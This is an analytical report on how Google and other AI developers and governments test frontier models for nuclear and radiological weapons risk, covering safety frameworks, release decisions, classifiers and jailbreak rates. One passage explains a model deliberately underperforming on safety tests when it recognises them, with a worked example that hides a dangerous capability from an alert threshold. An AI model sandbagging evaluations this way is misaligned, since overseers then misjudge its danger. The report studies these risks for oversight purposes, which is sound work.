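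The GovAI commentary objects that the section doesn't explain who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. If a nuclear physicist concluded that Gemini gives dangerous help, the published rules would not show who had to consider that finding, or whether that person was also responsible for launching a product.

Google may involve external experts "as needed" but doesn't guarantee them a role. The commentary contrasts this with Anthropic's promise to seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

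It is also unclear what level of risk counts as acceptable. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared companies' safety policies and found no consensus on how to determine this. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and says that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Some judgement is unavoidable because nobody has a reliable formula, but Google has not stated in advance how much extra risk it would tolerate, which a company can still do.

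### Rival models, trusted testers and governments

When Google assesses residual risk, it may consider other companies' models. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". In the invented example, Google would use Gemini's ten-point lead over a search engine to decide whether Gemini had reached a level, and could then use the two-point lead over the rival's model to decide whether to release Gemini.

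The reasoning is sound for a single release, because withholding Gemini protects hardly anyone if a plotter can already get the same help elsewhere. Google adds that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

Two companies could still each cite the other's model as a reason to accept weaker safeguards on their own. The comparison may also be wrong, because Google's example is a rival "at the same T/CCL" and the CBRN level covers four kinds of weapon. A rival model could have reached that level through biology and be useless for nuclear work, so it would not be a substitute for a Gemini model that had reached it through physics. A careful assessor would compare the models on the same nuclear tests.

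Google has relaxed a related clause on security. Under version 2.0, Google might lower the recommended protection for a model if it was no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". From version 3.0 on, the other models only need to have weaker security.

Version 3.1 added an exemption for low-risk releases, such as those to one or a few trusted testers. Google may skip the critical capability assessment for such a release if its governance function finds the risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a capability level. If that level is a CCL, Google also needs a safety case.

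Testing before a full assessment is often useful because outside experts need access to a model to find its dangers. The word "trusted" is the weak point, since Google sets no maximum number of people it can cover. A dozen scientists with security clearances pose little risk, but a private release to a large company could reach thousands of employees.

Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was withholding Gemini 4 Argon, a powerful model, from the public for the time being and giving it only to a limited group. The limited release doesn't mean Google used the exemption, and its October report on the model includes assessments against both CBRN levels.

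Google's promise to inform governments is narrow. The company aims to share information with the authorities if it judges that a model at a critical capability level poses an "unmitigated and material" risk to the public, and if sharing would help make AI safer. If Gemini reached the CBRN level and Google judged its safeguards adequate, the promise would not apply. In version 1.0 of its rules, the company was considering whether to alert outside bodies as soon as a model met its test thresholds, which would have been much earlier.

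Google qualifies the promise by citing confidentiality and proprietary and sensitive information. Those concerns are fair, since a detailed report on a model's nuclear abilities would be worth stealing. But Google's nuclear tests have to stay unclassified, and government scientists with access to secret information may be the only people who can recognise some dangerous answers. Under this clause, those scientists might not hear about a problem until Google, which lacks that information, had concluded there was one.

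### How nuclear weapons entered the rules

Google DeepMind (2024) described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models" when it announced the framework in May 2024. Version 1.0 had thresholds for biological weapons but none for chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. Google said it was already running tests in those three areas and might add them to the framework. It was therefore doing some form of nuclear testing at least two years before the listing reported in October 2026.

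Google DeepMind added nuclear weapons to its rules on 4 February 2025, when version 2.0 replaced the biological category with a CBRN one. A model reached the new level if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so greatly increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The footnote's example was a self-replicating weapon, which could be biological but not nuclear. Google seems to have extended a biological threshold to nuclear weapons without changing it much.

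Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced the present wording in September 2025. Flynn and colleagues explained that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. The new wording is less tied to biology but harder to test. An examiner can check directly whether Gemini helps with a scientific protocol, but to estimate additional expected harm, Google also has to know how likely a plot is to succeed and how many people it would hurt.

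| Version | Date | Nuclear weapons covered | Security recommended for this risk | Pausing when safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | No, only a candidate | None assigned | Google "would" pause release or development, or add other protocols |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Yes | RAND Level 2 | A response plan "may" include a pause |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Yes | Level 2 | No mention of a pause |
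| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Yes, with an added TCL | Level 2+ | No mention of a pause |

The last column shows a gradual loosening. Google still can't release a model outside the company if its own governance function finds the risk unacceptable, but the later versions no longer mention halting development. Google also wrote in version 3.0 that it believed it could "reliably prevent" the release of models with unacceptable risks, then removed the word "reliably" in version 3.1.

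Other changes made the rules stricter. Version 2.0 required a review of the safety case only before general release to the public, while version 3.0 required one before any external release. Version 3.1 added protection through the TCL and the higher security level.

### The laws behind the framework

Google wrote the first version of the framework voluntarily, but some of it now has legal force. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

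SB 53 also sets numerical thresholds for harm, which Google does not. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon is one of the causes it lists. The worst radiological plot on record, with 50 casualties, is almost exactly at the law's casualty threshold. If Google reserves "severe" for much larger disasters, the TCL may bring the smaller catastrophes covered by the law into Google's rules.

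The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and Google agreed in July 2025 to sign it. METR (2025) based an example company safety framework mainly on this code. The example includes named responsibilities, outside assessment, incident reporting and a yearly review. Version 3.1 of Google's framework clearly provides for the yearly review, but is vague about responsibilities and makes outside assessment optional.

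Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document on how they comply with these laws. Google does not appear to have done so, according to the GovAI commentary, so its safety rules probably also serve as its compliance document. The commentary tentatively supports not having a separate document, on the grounds that two frameworks are unnecessary.

This gives the framework's wording legal importance. A company that must follow its own published rules has a reason to write "may" and "aim to" instead of "will", because such a qualified promise is hard to break. If Google released a new Gemini model to the public without the required assessment, a regulator could probably prove it, but it would be much harder to prove that Google was wrong to call the remaining nuclear risk acceptable.

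## What Google has reported about Gemini

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies these rules to the Argon model. Google published the report in October, the month it opened Argon to the public. About twelve of the report's more than 90 pages cover the assessment of what Argon could contribute to CBRN weapons.

Google could not rule out that Argon had reached critical levels in biology and cybersecurity. Three months earlier, in July, Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) cited Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, as saying that Google had not yet seen a model reach a critical capability level. If a model were reaching one without appropriate mitigations, King said, "then we would not be launching". Google did launch Argon, so by King's standard it must have considered the safeguards good enough.

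Failing to rule out that a model has reached a critical level is a weaker result than finding that it has. Suppose a score of 80% on some test corresponds to the critical level, and a model scores 76% on 100 questions. The 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 84%, so the testers can't tell whether the model has reached that level. More questions would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't help if the testers doubted that 80% was the right threshold.

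The statement about biology is also very weak evidence about nuclear weapons, because a single critical level covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Argon might be close to that level in both fields, or close in biology and far below it in nuclear weapons, where fissile material is the main obstacle.

### The parts of the CBRN assessment

Google's assessment starts with threat modelling, followed by separate parts on the critical level (CCL) and the lower tracked level (TCL). Any judgement on nuclear and radiological ability would appear in those two parts. Its meaning would depend on the plots imagined in the threat modelling, as the meaning of the Amazon study's judgement depended on its smuggling plot.

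For radiological weapons, the TCL may matter more than the CCL, since a dirty bomb might do significant rather than severe harm. The TCL dates from April 2026, so Google's 2025 reports contain no earlier TCL result for comparison.

Google lists some "static evaluations" as additional to its assessment of the two levels. In a static evaluation, testers ask every model the same questions in the same way. This is useful for comparing Argon with an older Gemini, but it doesn't measure uplift. By calling these tests additional, Google implies that it bases its judgement mainly on other evidence, which is sensible.

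The assessment also covers outside testing in about a page, then discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested. This is harmless if the model answers as well as it otherwise would, but a model that deliberately gives worse answers during a test will look safer than it is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model could answer 80% of a set of nuclear questions and the alert threshold is 70%. The model recognises 60% of the questions as part of a safety test and deliberately fails a quarter of those. It loses 15% of its correct answers, so its score falls to 0.8 × 0.85 = 68% and Google sees no alert. A longer test would not help, because the model would still fail the same share of questions.

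Testers can look for this by reading the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. They can also reword questions to resemble ordinary requests and see whether the scores change. Neither check is conclusive, since the written reasoning may leave out things that affect the answer, and the reworded questions may be easier or harder than the originals.

Google wants its nuclear expert to develop harmless stand-ins for weapons questions, mainly for legal reasons. These proxies could also measure Gemini's ability more accurately, because they are much harder to recognise as weapons tests than direct questions about a bomb. A question about a faulty simulation of a star looks like astrophysics homework. Gemini might well identify it as a test, but would have little reason to connect it with weapons.

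### Thirteen days of restricted access

On 30 September, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". The first users were a select group of people who defend computer systems, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). They got access through Google's Fairwind Program, a trusted access scheme that gives vetted users abilities Google withholds from everyone else.

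The details of Argon's release suggest that Google's safety concerns about the model were related to cybersecurity. Google said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Attackers could also use a model that finds such flaws, so there is a good case for giving defenders access first. The restriction therefore seems unrelated to Google's search for a nuclear expert, which was in the news three weeks later.

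That reasoning doesn't apply to nuclear weapons. Giving a few security companies access to Argon two weeks early may be enough to repair some software before attackers can use the same model, but it can't make a store of radioactive material much safer. If Argon did give dangerous nuclear help, Google would have to rely on its safeguards or keep the model restricted for much longer.

It also matters which safeguards Google removed for the Fairwind users, whose access Kovacs called "guardrail-free" in the headline. A security specialist has ordinary reasons to ask for code that exploits a flaw, but not to ask for help with a nuclear weapon. Google could therefore lift the cybersecurity restrictions for this group, but would have little reason to lift the CBRN ones.

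Google has used restricted access in biology too. Axios reported in its July article on Google's work against bioweapons that the company classifies these releases under its framework as "low-risk" rather than as public deployments. Such releases can go ahead before the full assessment.

Argon's restricted period ended on 13 October. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in a second post, *Gemini 4 Argon*, that the model was open to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Subscribers to Google's paid AI plans could use it in the Gemini app and in Google Search, according to an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google also widened access to the Fairwind Program.

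### The safeguards on the public model

Google described the protections the same day in a post titled *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). According to Punto Informatico's summary of the post, in Google's internal tests Argon refused dangerous requests, such as those about building biological weapons, and blocked more CBRN prompts than earlier models did.

Google also added live protection against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. One safeguard examines the request and the rest of the conversation. Another uses components inside the model to detect dangerous requests that look innocent. While Argon works on an answer, Google monitors its reasoning and can cut off a conversation that becomes dangerous.

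The last of these could help with dual-use nuclear questions, whose wording alone may not reveal what the person wants. Argon's reasoning might show that it was starting to apply the physics to a weapon. But a system that interrupts such reasoning has to recognise weapons physics, and Google would need an expert to judge whether it can.

The claim that Argon blocks more CBRN prompts is encouraging, but a combined figure can hide a weakness in one field. Suppose Google tried 900 chemical or biological prompts and 100 radiological or nuclear ones, and an older model blocked 90% of each group, or 900 in all. If Argon blocked 95% of the chemical and biological prompts but only 60% of the radiological and nuclear ones, it would block 915 in all, despite being much worse at blocking radiological and nuclear requests.

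Readers can't tell whether the safeguards have improved without also knowing how often they block harmless questions, because Gemini could block every CBRN prompt by refusing to discuss science.

### Whether Google tested nuclear requests

Google's report includes a test of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) requests under "coverage evaluations". Coverage normally means whether safeguards catch the full range of dangerous requests, including plainly worded ones. A separate part of the report, on adversarial robustness, deals with whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks, and it has a heading that names only "Chemical & Biological Harm". Given the CBRN test, that heading is not evidence that Google ignored nuclear requests.

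The difference between the two tests still matters, because Argon might refuse every plain request about nuclear weapons but answer one that uses a clever jailbreak, and a coverage test alone would not reveal that. Google may also have included some nuclear prompts in a test whose title mentions only its two main subjects.

A company might have practical reasons to test jailbreaks more thoroughly in chemistry and biology than in nuclear physics. To judge how serious a jailbreak is, someone has to read the answer and decide how much help it gives. Few people can do that in nuclear physics, and secrecy rules complicate marking and storing sensitive answers. The expert in the October 2026 listing would be well qualified to design a test that avoids these problems, perhaps by checking whether jailbreaks get Gemini to break a harmless rule in the same branch of physics.

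### How the earlier results compare

In 2025, Google published *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* and *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, both of which are model cards, or short descriptions of a model's abilities and limits. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* followed in November with more basic information than earlier cards. Its separate risk assessment of that model, *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, covered CBRN, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and included an exploratory look at misalignment.

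King's statement in July 2026 implies that none of these models had reached the critical CBRN level for nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as biological ones. It doesn't show how close any model came.

| Model | Google's rules at the time | Position on the critical CBRN level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think (2025) | Version 2.0 | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Version 3.0 | Not reached |
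| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Version 3.1 | Google could not rule it out in biology |

The change between Gemini 3 Pro and Argon probably reflects a real increase in ability, because the wording of the critical level barely changed in that period. Comparisons with the 2.5 models are less reliable because Google reworded the level in September 2025, and the same model could reach it under one wording but not the other.

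In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind described the category as CBRN "information risks". The phrase suits a chatbot that mainly supplies information, but it fits less well as newer Gemini models become increasingly able to run simulations and carry out long tasks by themselves.

### Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, 15 days after it opened Argon to the public. In the announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called Carbon Google's strongest model and emphasised its cybersecurity abilities and its "long horizon" ability to keep working on a task with many steps. Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November.

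At this pace, slow and expensive tests for nuclear risks are hard to repeat for every release, and Google does not have to do so. Carbon's long tasks deserve particular attention because a model that knows no more physics than Argon could still be more useful to a weapons programme if it can spend hours finding and correcting its own mistakes.

Gray Swan, an outside company, has tested Neon's safeguards. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, a single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Neon and a 6.2% chance of getting help with biological ones. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out a day earlier, the chance was about a quarter as high for chemical weapons (1.4%) and about half as high for biological ones (2.9%).

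The gap matters more when someone keeps trying. If someone made 20 independent attempts at a biological request and nobody closed the account, the chance of at least one success would be about 72% for Neon (1 − 0.938²⁰) and about 45% for Astra. Real attempts are not independent, because a person learns from failures and may repeat a method that cannot work. These percentages are therefore better for comparing the two models than for predicting what an attacker would achieve.

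Gray Swan's results also can't be extended to nuclear weapons, because none of the tracker's nine risk areas is nuclear or radiological. The four that Gray Swan classes as catastrophic are chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Neon may be better at protecting nuclear information than biological information, because questions about nuclear weapons often contain distinctive terms. It may also be worse, because Google has had less practice protecting nuclear information.

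### What an outsider can check

Anyone with a Gemini subscription can test some of Google's claims about safeguards. A researcher could write a set of plainly worded nuclear and radiological requests, send them to Argon and to an older model, and count the refusals. This is easier than testing ability, because a refusal contains nothing secret and can be recognized without an answer key. The researcher would have to handle any answers from Argon carefully, and Google might close the account.

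Gemini's abilities are much harder for outsiders to check, because they need a version without the safeguards and only Google can provide one. They therefore depend on Google, or on testers to whom Google has given access, for evidence about how dangerous the underlying model is.

A biological test of a rival model shows how much a tester chosen by the developer can publish. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes access to several versions of OpenAI's model, including one without biological safeguards. SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

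In that time, SecureBio found that an early version with the external filters turned off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. The account covers what the testers had access to, what they found and what the company changed.

Google's report on Argon also has sections on outside testing, both general and CBRN-specific. To judge this testing on nuclear risks, a reader would need to know whether the testers included nuclear specialists, had access to a model without safeguards, and were free to publish results that Google disliked. The GovAI commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concluded more generally that the company's rules still rely on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

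Google has good reason to keep its nuclear questions and answers secret, but it could still give separate results for each kind of weapon. It could state whether Argon was below each of the two CBRN levels for nuclear and for radiological weapons, how many specialists worked on the judgement, and how confident they were. These details would let readers compare the next Gemini model with Argon without helping anyone build a weapon.

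## How other developers and governments test for the same risk

Google's nuclear expert would work inside the company and use only open information. A developer can instead ask government specialists to test its model in a classified setting, or bring in outside evaluators, as Amazon did with Nemesys.

| Who tests | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of weapons | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
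| Company experts | Access to every version | Open information only | Their employer wants to release the model |
| Government specialists | Whatever the developer provides | Open and secret information | They can publish little and may be slow |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer provides | Usually open information | They often depend on the developer for pay as well as access |

These arrangements overlap. The nine specialists who tested OpenAI's o1 came from outside the company, but OpenAI reported that a senior member of its own national security team had found them. The company screened them for experience in industry and government, so some probably knew secrets they could not use.

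### The NNSA's tests of Claude

The clearest public example of government testing began in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency wanted to know whether people could misuse Claude for tasks such as developing nuclear weapons. Its staff tested the model in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

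Testing Claude on a classified system avoids one of the hardest problems with open testing, which is that the model might combine public facts into something secret. A classified system is allowed to hold such a reply, and the testers can discuss it with cleared colleagues. They can also ask about the real weapons problem instead of a harmless stand-in.

The tests were slow, however. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the NNSA planned to keep red-teaming it until February 2025, about eight months after the public gained access. Testing on this schedule can't inform the decision to release a model, though it can improve the safeguards on later ones.

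In August 2025, after a year of red-teaming, Anthropic described its partnership with the government to test Claude. It did not report what the testers had found, so outsiders don't know whether Claude gave any dangerous help.

### A classifier for nuclear conversations

The NNSA and Anthropic then built a tool to spot misuse. The agency listed signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it, and Anthropic turned it into a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email.

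The NNSA and Anthropic could not give each other real examples to test the classifier on, because the agency had to protect secrets and the company had to protect its users' privacy. Anthropic therefore used sample prompts from the agency to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The company ran these through the classifier, the NNSA checked the resulting labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

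In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right, which is the source of the "96% accuracy" in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

These percentages also show what the test contained. Every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed, so if *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

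0.052 × *h* = 0.038, which gives *h* ≈ 0.73

If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. Harmful prompts make up a much smaller share of real conversations, because very few people who ask Claude about nuclear physics want to build a bomb.

That makes the false alarm rate very important, and 81 harmless prompts are too few to measure it well. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would get through 81 of them without a mistake about 44% of the time, since 0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44. Suppose it then monitored 100,000 nuclear conversations, ten of which were harmful. It would catch nine or ten of the harmful ones and also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in a hundred would be real. (A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the same conversations.)

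Anthropic found false alarms when it began running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations as possible misuse. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second system that summarises many flagged conversations together, providing enough context to recognise discussion of the news.

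The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the results on artificial prompts, because the red-teamers hadn't designed their prompts for the classifier. But they were deliberately using alarming prompts in a routine exercise, while a careful physicist from a state programme might ask only questions that look like ordinary research.

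Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that Anthropic's classifier does anything useful. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, Khlaaf calls the company's promise "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

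The argument is sound for secrets that nobody could work out from public sources, but weaker where combining public facts may be enough, as in Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Khlaaf's criticism still exposes a gap, because without the results of the NNSA's red-teaming, outsiders cannot tell how much danger there was for the classifier to reduce.

### When the government and the developer fall out

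On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The dispute arose because Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement.

The order put the nuclear partnership in doubt as well. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Agencies had six months to phase the technology out. The department does not seem to have announced its decision on the nuclear work. That work may already have been winding down, since Anthropic had listed the classifier among its "past projects" with the department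 in a post about a possible new partnership.

Some cooperation on security continued. By June, US agencies had worked with Anthropic to look for weaknesses in classified government systems, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). That work was about hacking, so it is weak evidence that testing for nuclear risks continued.

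Anthropic can run its classifier without the NNSA, but updating the list of warning signs would be harder because the agency wrote it with knowledge that Anthropic lacks. A developer that relies on one government partner for this knowledge can lose access to it over a dispute unrelated to proliferation.

### Anthropic's own nuclear staff

In July 2026 Anthropic also advertised for an "Enforcement Analyst focused on Radiological & Nuclear Harms", one of several such jobs that Axios first reported. Constantin put the pay in the middle to upper $200,000s, about the top of the range for Google's nuclear expert. Anthropic wanted someone who knew the field and could think like an attacker, and the job did not involve coding.

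An enforcement analyst deals with people who are already using the model. Google's expert would mostly work earlier, on tests that help decide whether to release it. Both jobs require recognising dangerous answers, so they need similar knowledge, but an analyst also learns what real users ask, which could improve the tests for the next model.

In July 2025, Anthropic advertised a job closer to Google's. The researcher would build nuclear evaluations, measure uplift, and train classifiers to tell civilian nuclear programmes from weapons programmes. The team already tested uplift with government laboratories and national security agencies. Anthropic preferred candidates who could handle classified information, and it presented work with "highly classified nuclear data" as one of the job's attractions. Google, by contrast, wants its expert to be able to show that the work is unclassified.

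Anthropic's published tests are nevertheless mostly about other weapons. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 limits its weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons and has no section on nuclear ones. The biological work included expert red-teaming, a 16-hour planning exercise with five biologists, and a comparison with 57 people who had tried the same design problem. Anthropic may have nuclear results that it has not published.

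One of Anthropic's chemical results shows the risk of relying on a single expert in nuclear testing. Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple search, to 4, for rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. Two chemistry experts thought the help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. A company with only one nuclear expert would not know that another specialist might disagree.

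### OpenAI's change of priorities

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, OpenAI placed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in a single tracked category with graded levels of danger. In April 2025 it kept tracking biological and chemical threats and moved nuclear and radiological ones to a list of "Research Categories". OpenAI describes these as areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. It said it was developing threat models and advanced evaluations for these areas.

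*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, criticised much of the new framework but accepted this change. It said that biology was by far the biggest of the four threats and that setting priorities was reasonable.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, gives fuller reasons. The company prioritises biological tests because it thinks a biological attack could be more severe. It points out that building a nuclear weapon takes a great deal of expertise, much of it classified, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. It concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context", and says it will keep working on threat models and consult national security experts.

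The framework lists nuclear and radiological attacks among the risks it covers, but its tiers are mostly about biology. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives a novice meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021 in creating "known biological or chemical threats". Tier 3 includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new kind of threat, which could in principle be nuclear, but the examples are biological. If a future model greatly helped a novice plan a radiological attack, it is unclear which tier above the lowest would apply.

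OpenAI's reasons also apply much better to nuclear weapons than to radiological ones, which need no fissile material. The barriers to nuclear weapons are therefore a poor reason to give radiological tests the same low priority, especially given the Amazon study's radiological result.

OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If it can't fully study models' nuclear ability, it presumably can't rule out every dangerous form of it either, so the same caution would mean adding strong nuclear safeguards by default. OpenAI could respond that fissile material is hard to obtain, but that argument is much weaker for a state than for a small group.

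### xAI and Meta

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took a simpler position in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025): "We do not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities." It gave two main reasons. Governments restrict the relevant information, so a model is unlikely to have seen it in training, and they closely monitor nuclear materials, so a would-be bomb maker would struggle to get any. xAI also instructs Grok to refuse requests about developing these weapons.

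The first reason is close to Khlaaf's and has the same weakness. The second, like OpenAI's, leaves out radiological weapons. xAI's filters, which block requests before Grok answers them, cover biological and chemical weapons. The company doesn't list nuclear weapons as a subject the filters cover, so it relies mainly on Grok's own refusals for those requests.

xAI can hardly have skipped the tests because Grok 4 was bad at science. On a test of practical virology problems, Grok 4 scored 60% or more where human experts scored 22%. A model that strong in one technical field may well be strong in physics. xAI wrote the card in August 2025 for a model that newer ones have since replaced, and it may have changed its mind.

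Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, sets thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for nuclear or radiological ones. Meta had also released its Llama models with open weights. Testing before release is more important for such models because the developer can't add a classifier like Anthropic's later.

| Developer | Document | Could nuclear ability alone reach a formal danger level? |
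|---|---|---|
| Google | *Frontier Safety Framework*, April 2026 | Yes, the CBRN levels cover all four kinds of weapon |
| OpenAI | *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Not Tier 2, and Tier 3 is unclear |
| Anthropic | *System Card*, September 2026 | No weapons threshold that covers it |
| xAI | *Grok 4 Model Card*, August 2025 | Not tested |
| Meta | *Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025 | No |

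Google's written rules give nuclear weapons more weight than most developers' rules do. They set a capability threshold that a model's nuclear ability could reach, and Google can't apply that threshold properly without someone who can judge the model's answers. This is partly why Google needs a nuclear expert, and a rival with no such threshold has less need of one.

### Why biology gets more attention

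The companies' explanations for testing biology first confuse physical barriers, which make a nuclear attack less likely, with secrecy, which makes the risk harder to measure. A developer that has no nuclear test because the subject is classified should be less certain about the danger and should not treat the missing result as reassuring.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) explains that, without realistic information about threats and weaknesses, private companies struggle to write test questions, work out the paths to harm, and decide what result should count as dangerous. The Forum prefers to study the security of nuclear sites, but this only partly solves the problem because the details of how a site protects itself are often sensitive or classified too.

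A focus on site security also changes what a company has to test. The Forum's experts worried about abilities such as deceiving or manipulating a nuclear plant's staff, perhaps to recruit an insider. A model that could do this would be just as useful against a bank or a water company, so developers might learn more from their general tests of manipulation and hacking than from physics questions.

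Biology is also easier to test. Several groups have published or shared tests that any developer can use, including the virology test on which xAI reported Grok's score. With these, a developer can compare its model with experts and rival models in a few hours. Few such tests exist for nuclear risks, and the Forum lists creating shared ones that contain no secrets as work still to be done. Until those exist, companies will probably keep testing biology more, partly because they already know how to do it.

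### The American and British institutes

Government institutes test AI models in both the United States (the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and Britain (the AI Security Institute). They have published more about biology and hacking than about nuclear weapons. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards. The NNSA was red-teaming Claude 3.5 Sonnet for nuclear risks in the same months.

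The United States divided this work deliberately. A national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024 told the Department of Energy, mainly through the NNSA, to develop nuclear and radiological tests, including classified ones, and told the American institute to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks. In November 2024 the institute set up a task force on national security testing that covered nuclear security and included the Department of Energy and several of its laboratories.

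*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, still names nuclear and radiological weapons among the risks that the institute should evaluate with other agencies. As far as is known, neither government has published nuclear test results for a named commercial model. They may have tested more than they have announced, since a finding that a model can help with a weapon is the kind of result they would keep secret.

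The British institute has studied removing dangerous material from a model's training data as a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum mentions this as a possible protection for nuclear information but says its effectiveness is still uncertain. Filtering could ensure that xAI's assumption about training data, which is now only likely, is true. It would be less effective against dangerous conclusions that a model can reach from ordinary physics.

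In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for the government to examine the most advanced AI models before release. The Associated Press reported that officials could spend up to a month vetting models for national security risks and that developers would take part voluntarily. The framework is probably broad enough to cover nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether officials use it to test for nuclear risks. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration would not disclose details of the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

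A month is also short for this subject, given how long the NNSA spent testing Claude. Officials could still do useful work in that time if they had already written the questions and kept them ready on a classified system.

### Whether developers should run the tests

The best argument for leaving nuclear tests to developers is that they have the model. Anthropic tests several versions during training, including one without the usual safeguards, and Google could do the same with Gemini. A company physicist can try a new version within hours and ask a colleague why it behaves oddly. A government team working at the NNSA's 2024 pace would still have been testing Gemini 4 Argon when Google released Neon seven weeks later.

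Supporters of outside testing can reply that developers decide whether to give testers access. Speed also depends as much on preparation as on who does the testing. A nuclear team could perhaps match the four days that SecureBio needed for its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, but only if somebody has already paid for the experts, the questions and a secure computer system.

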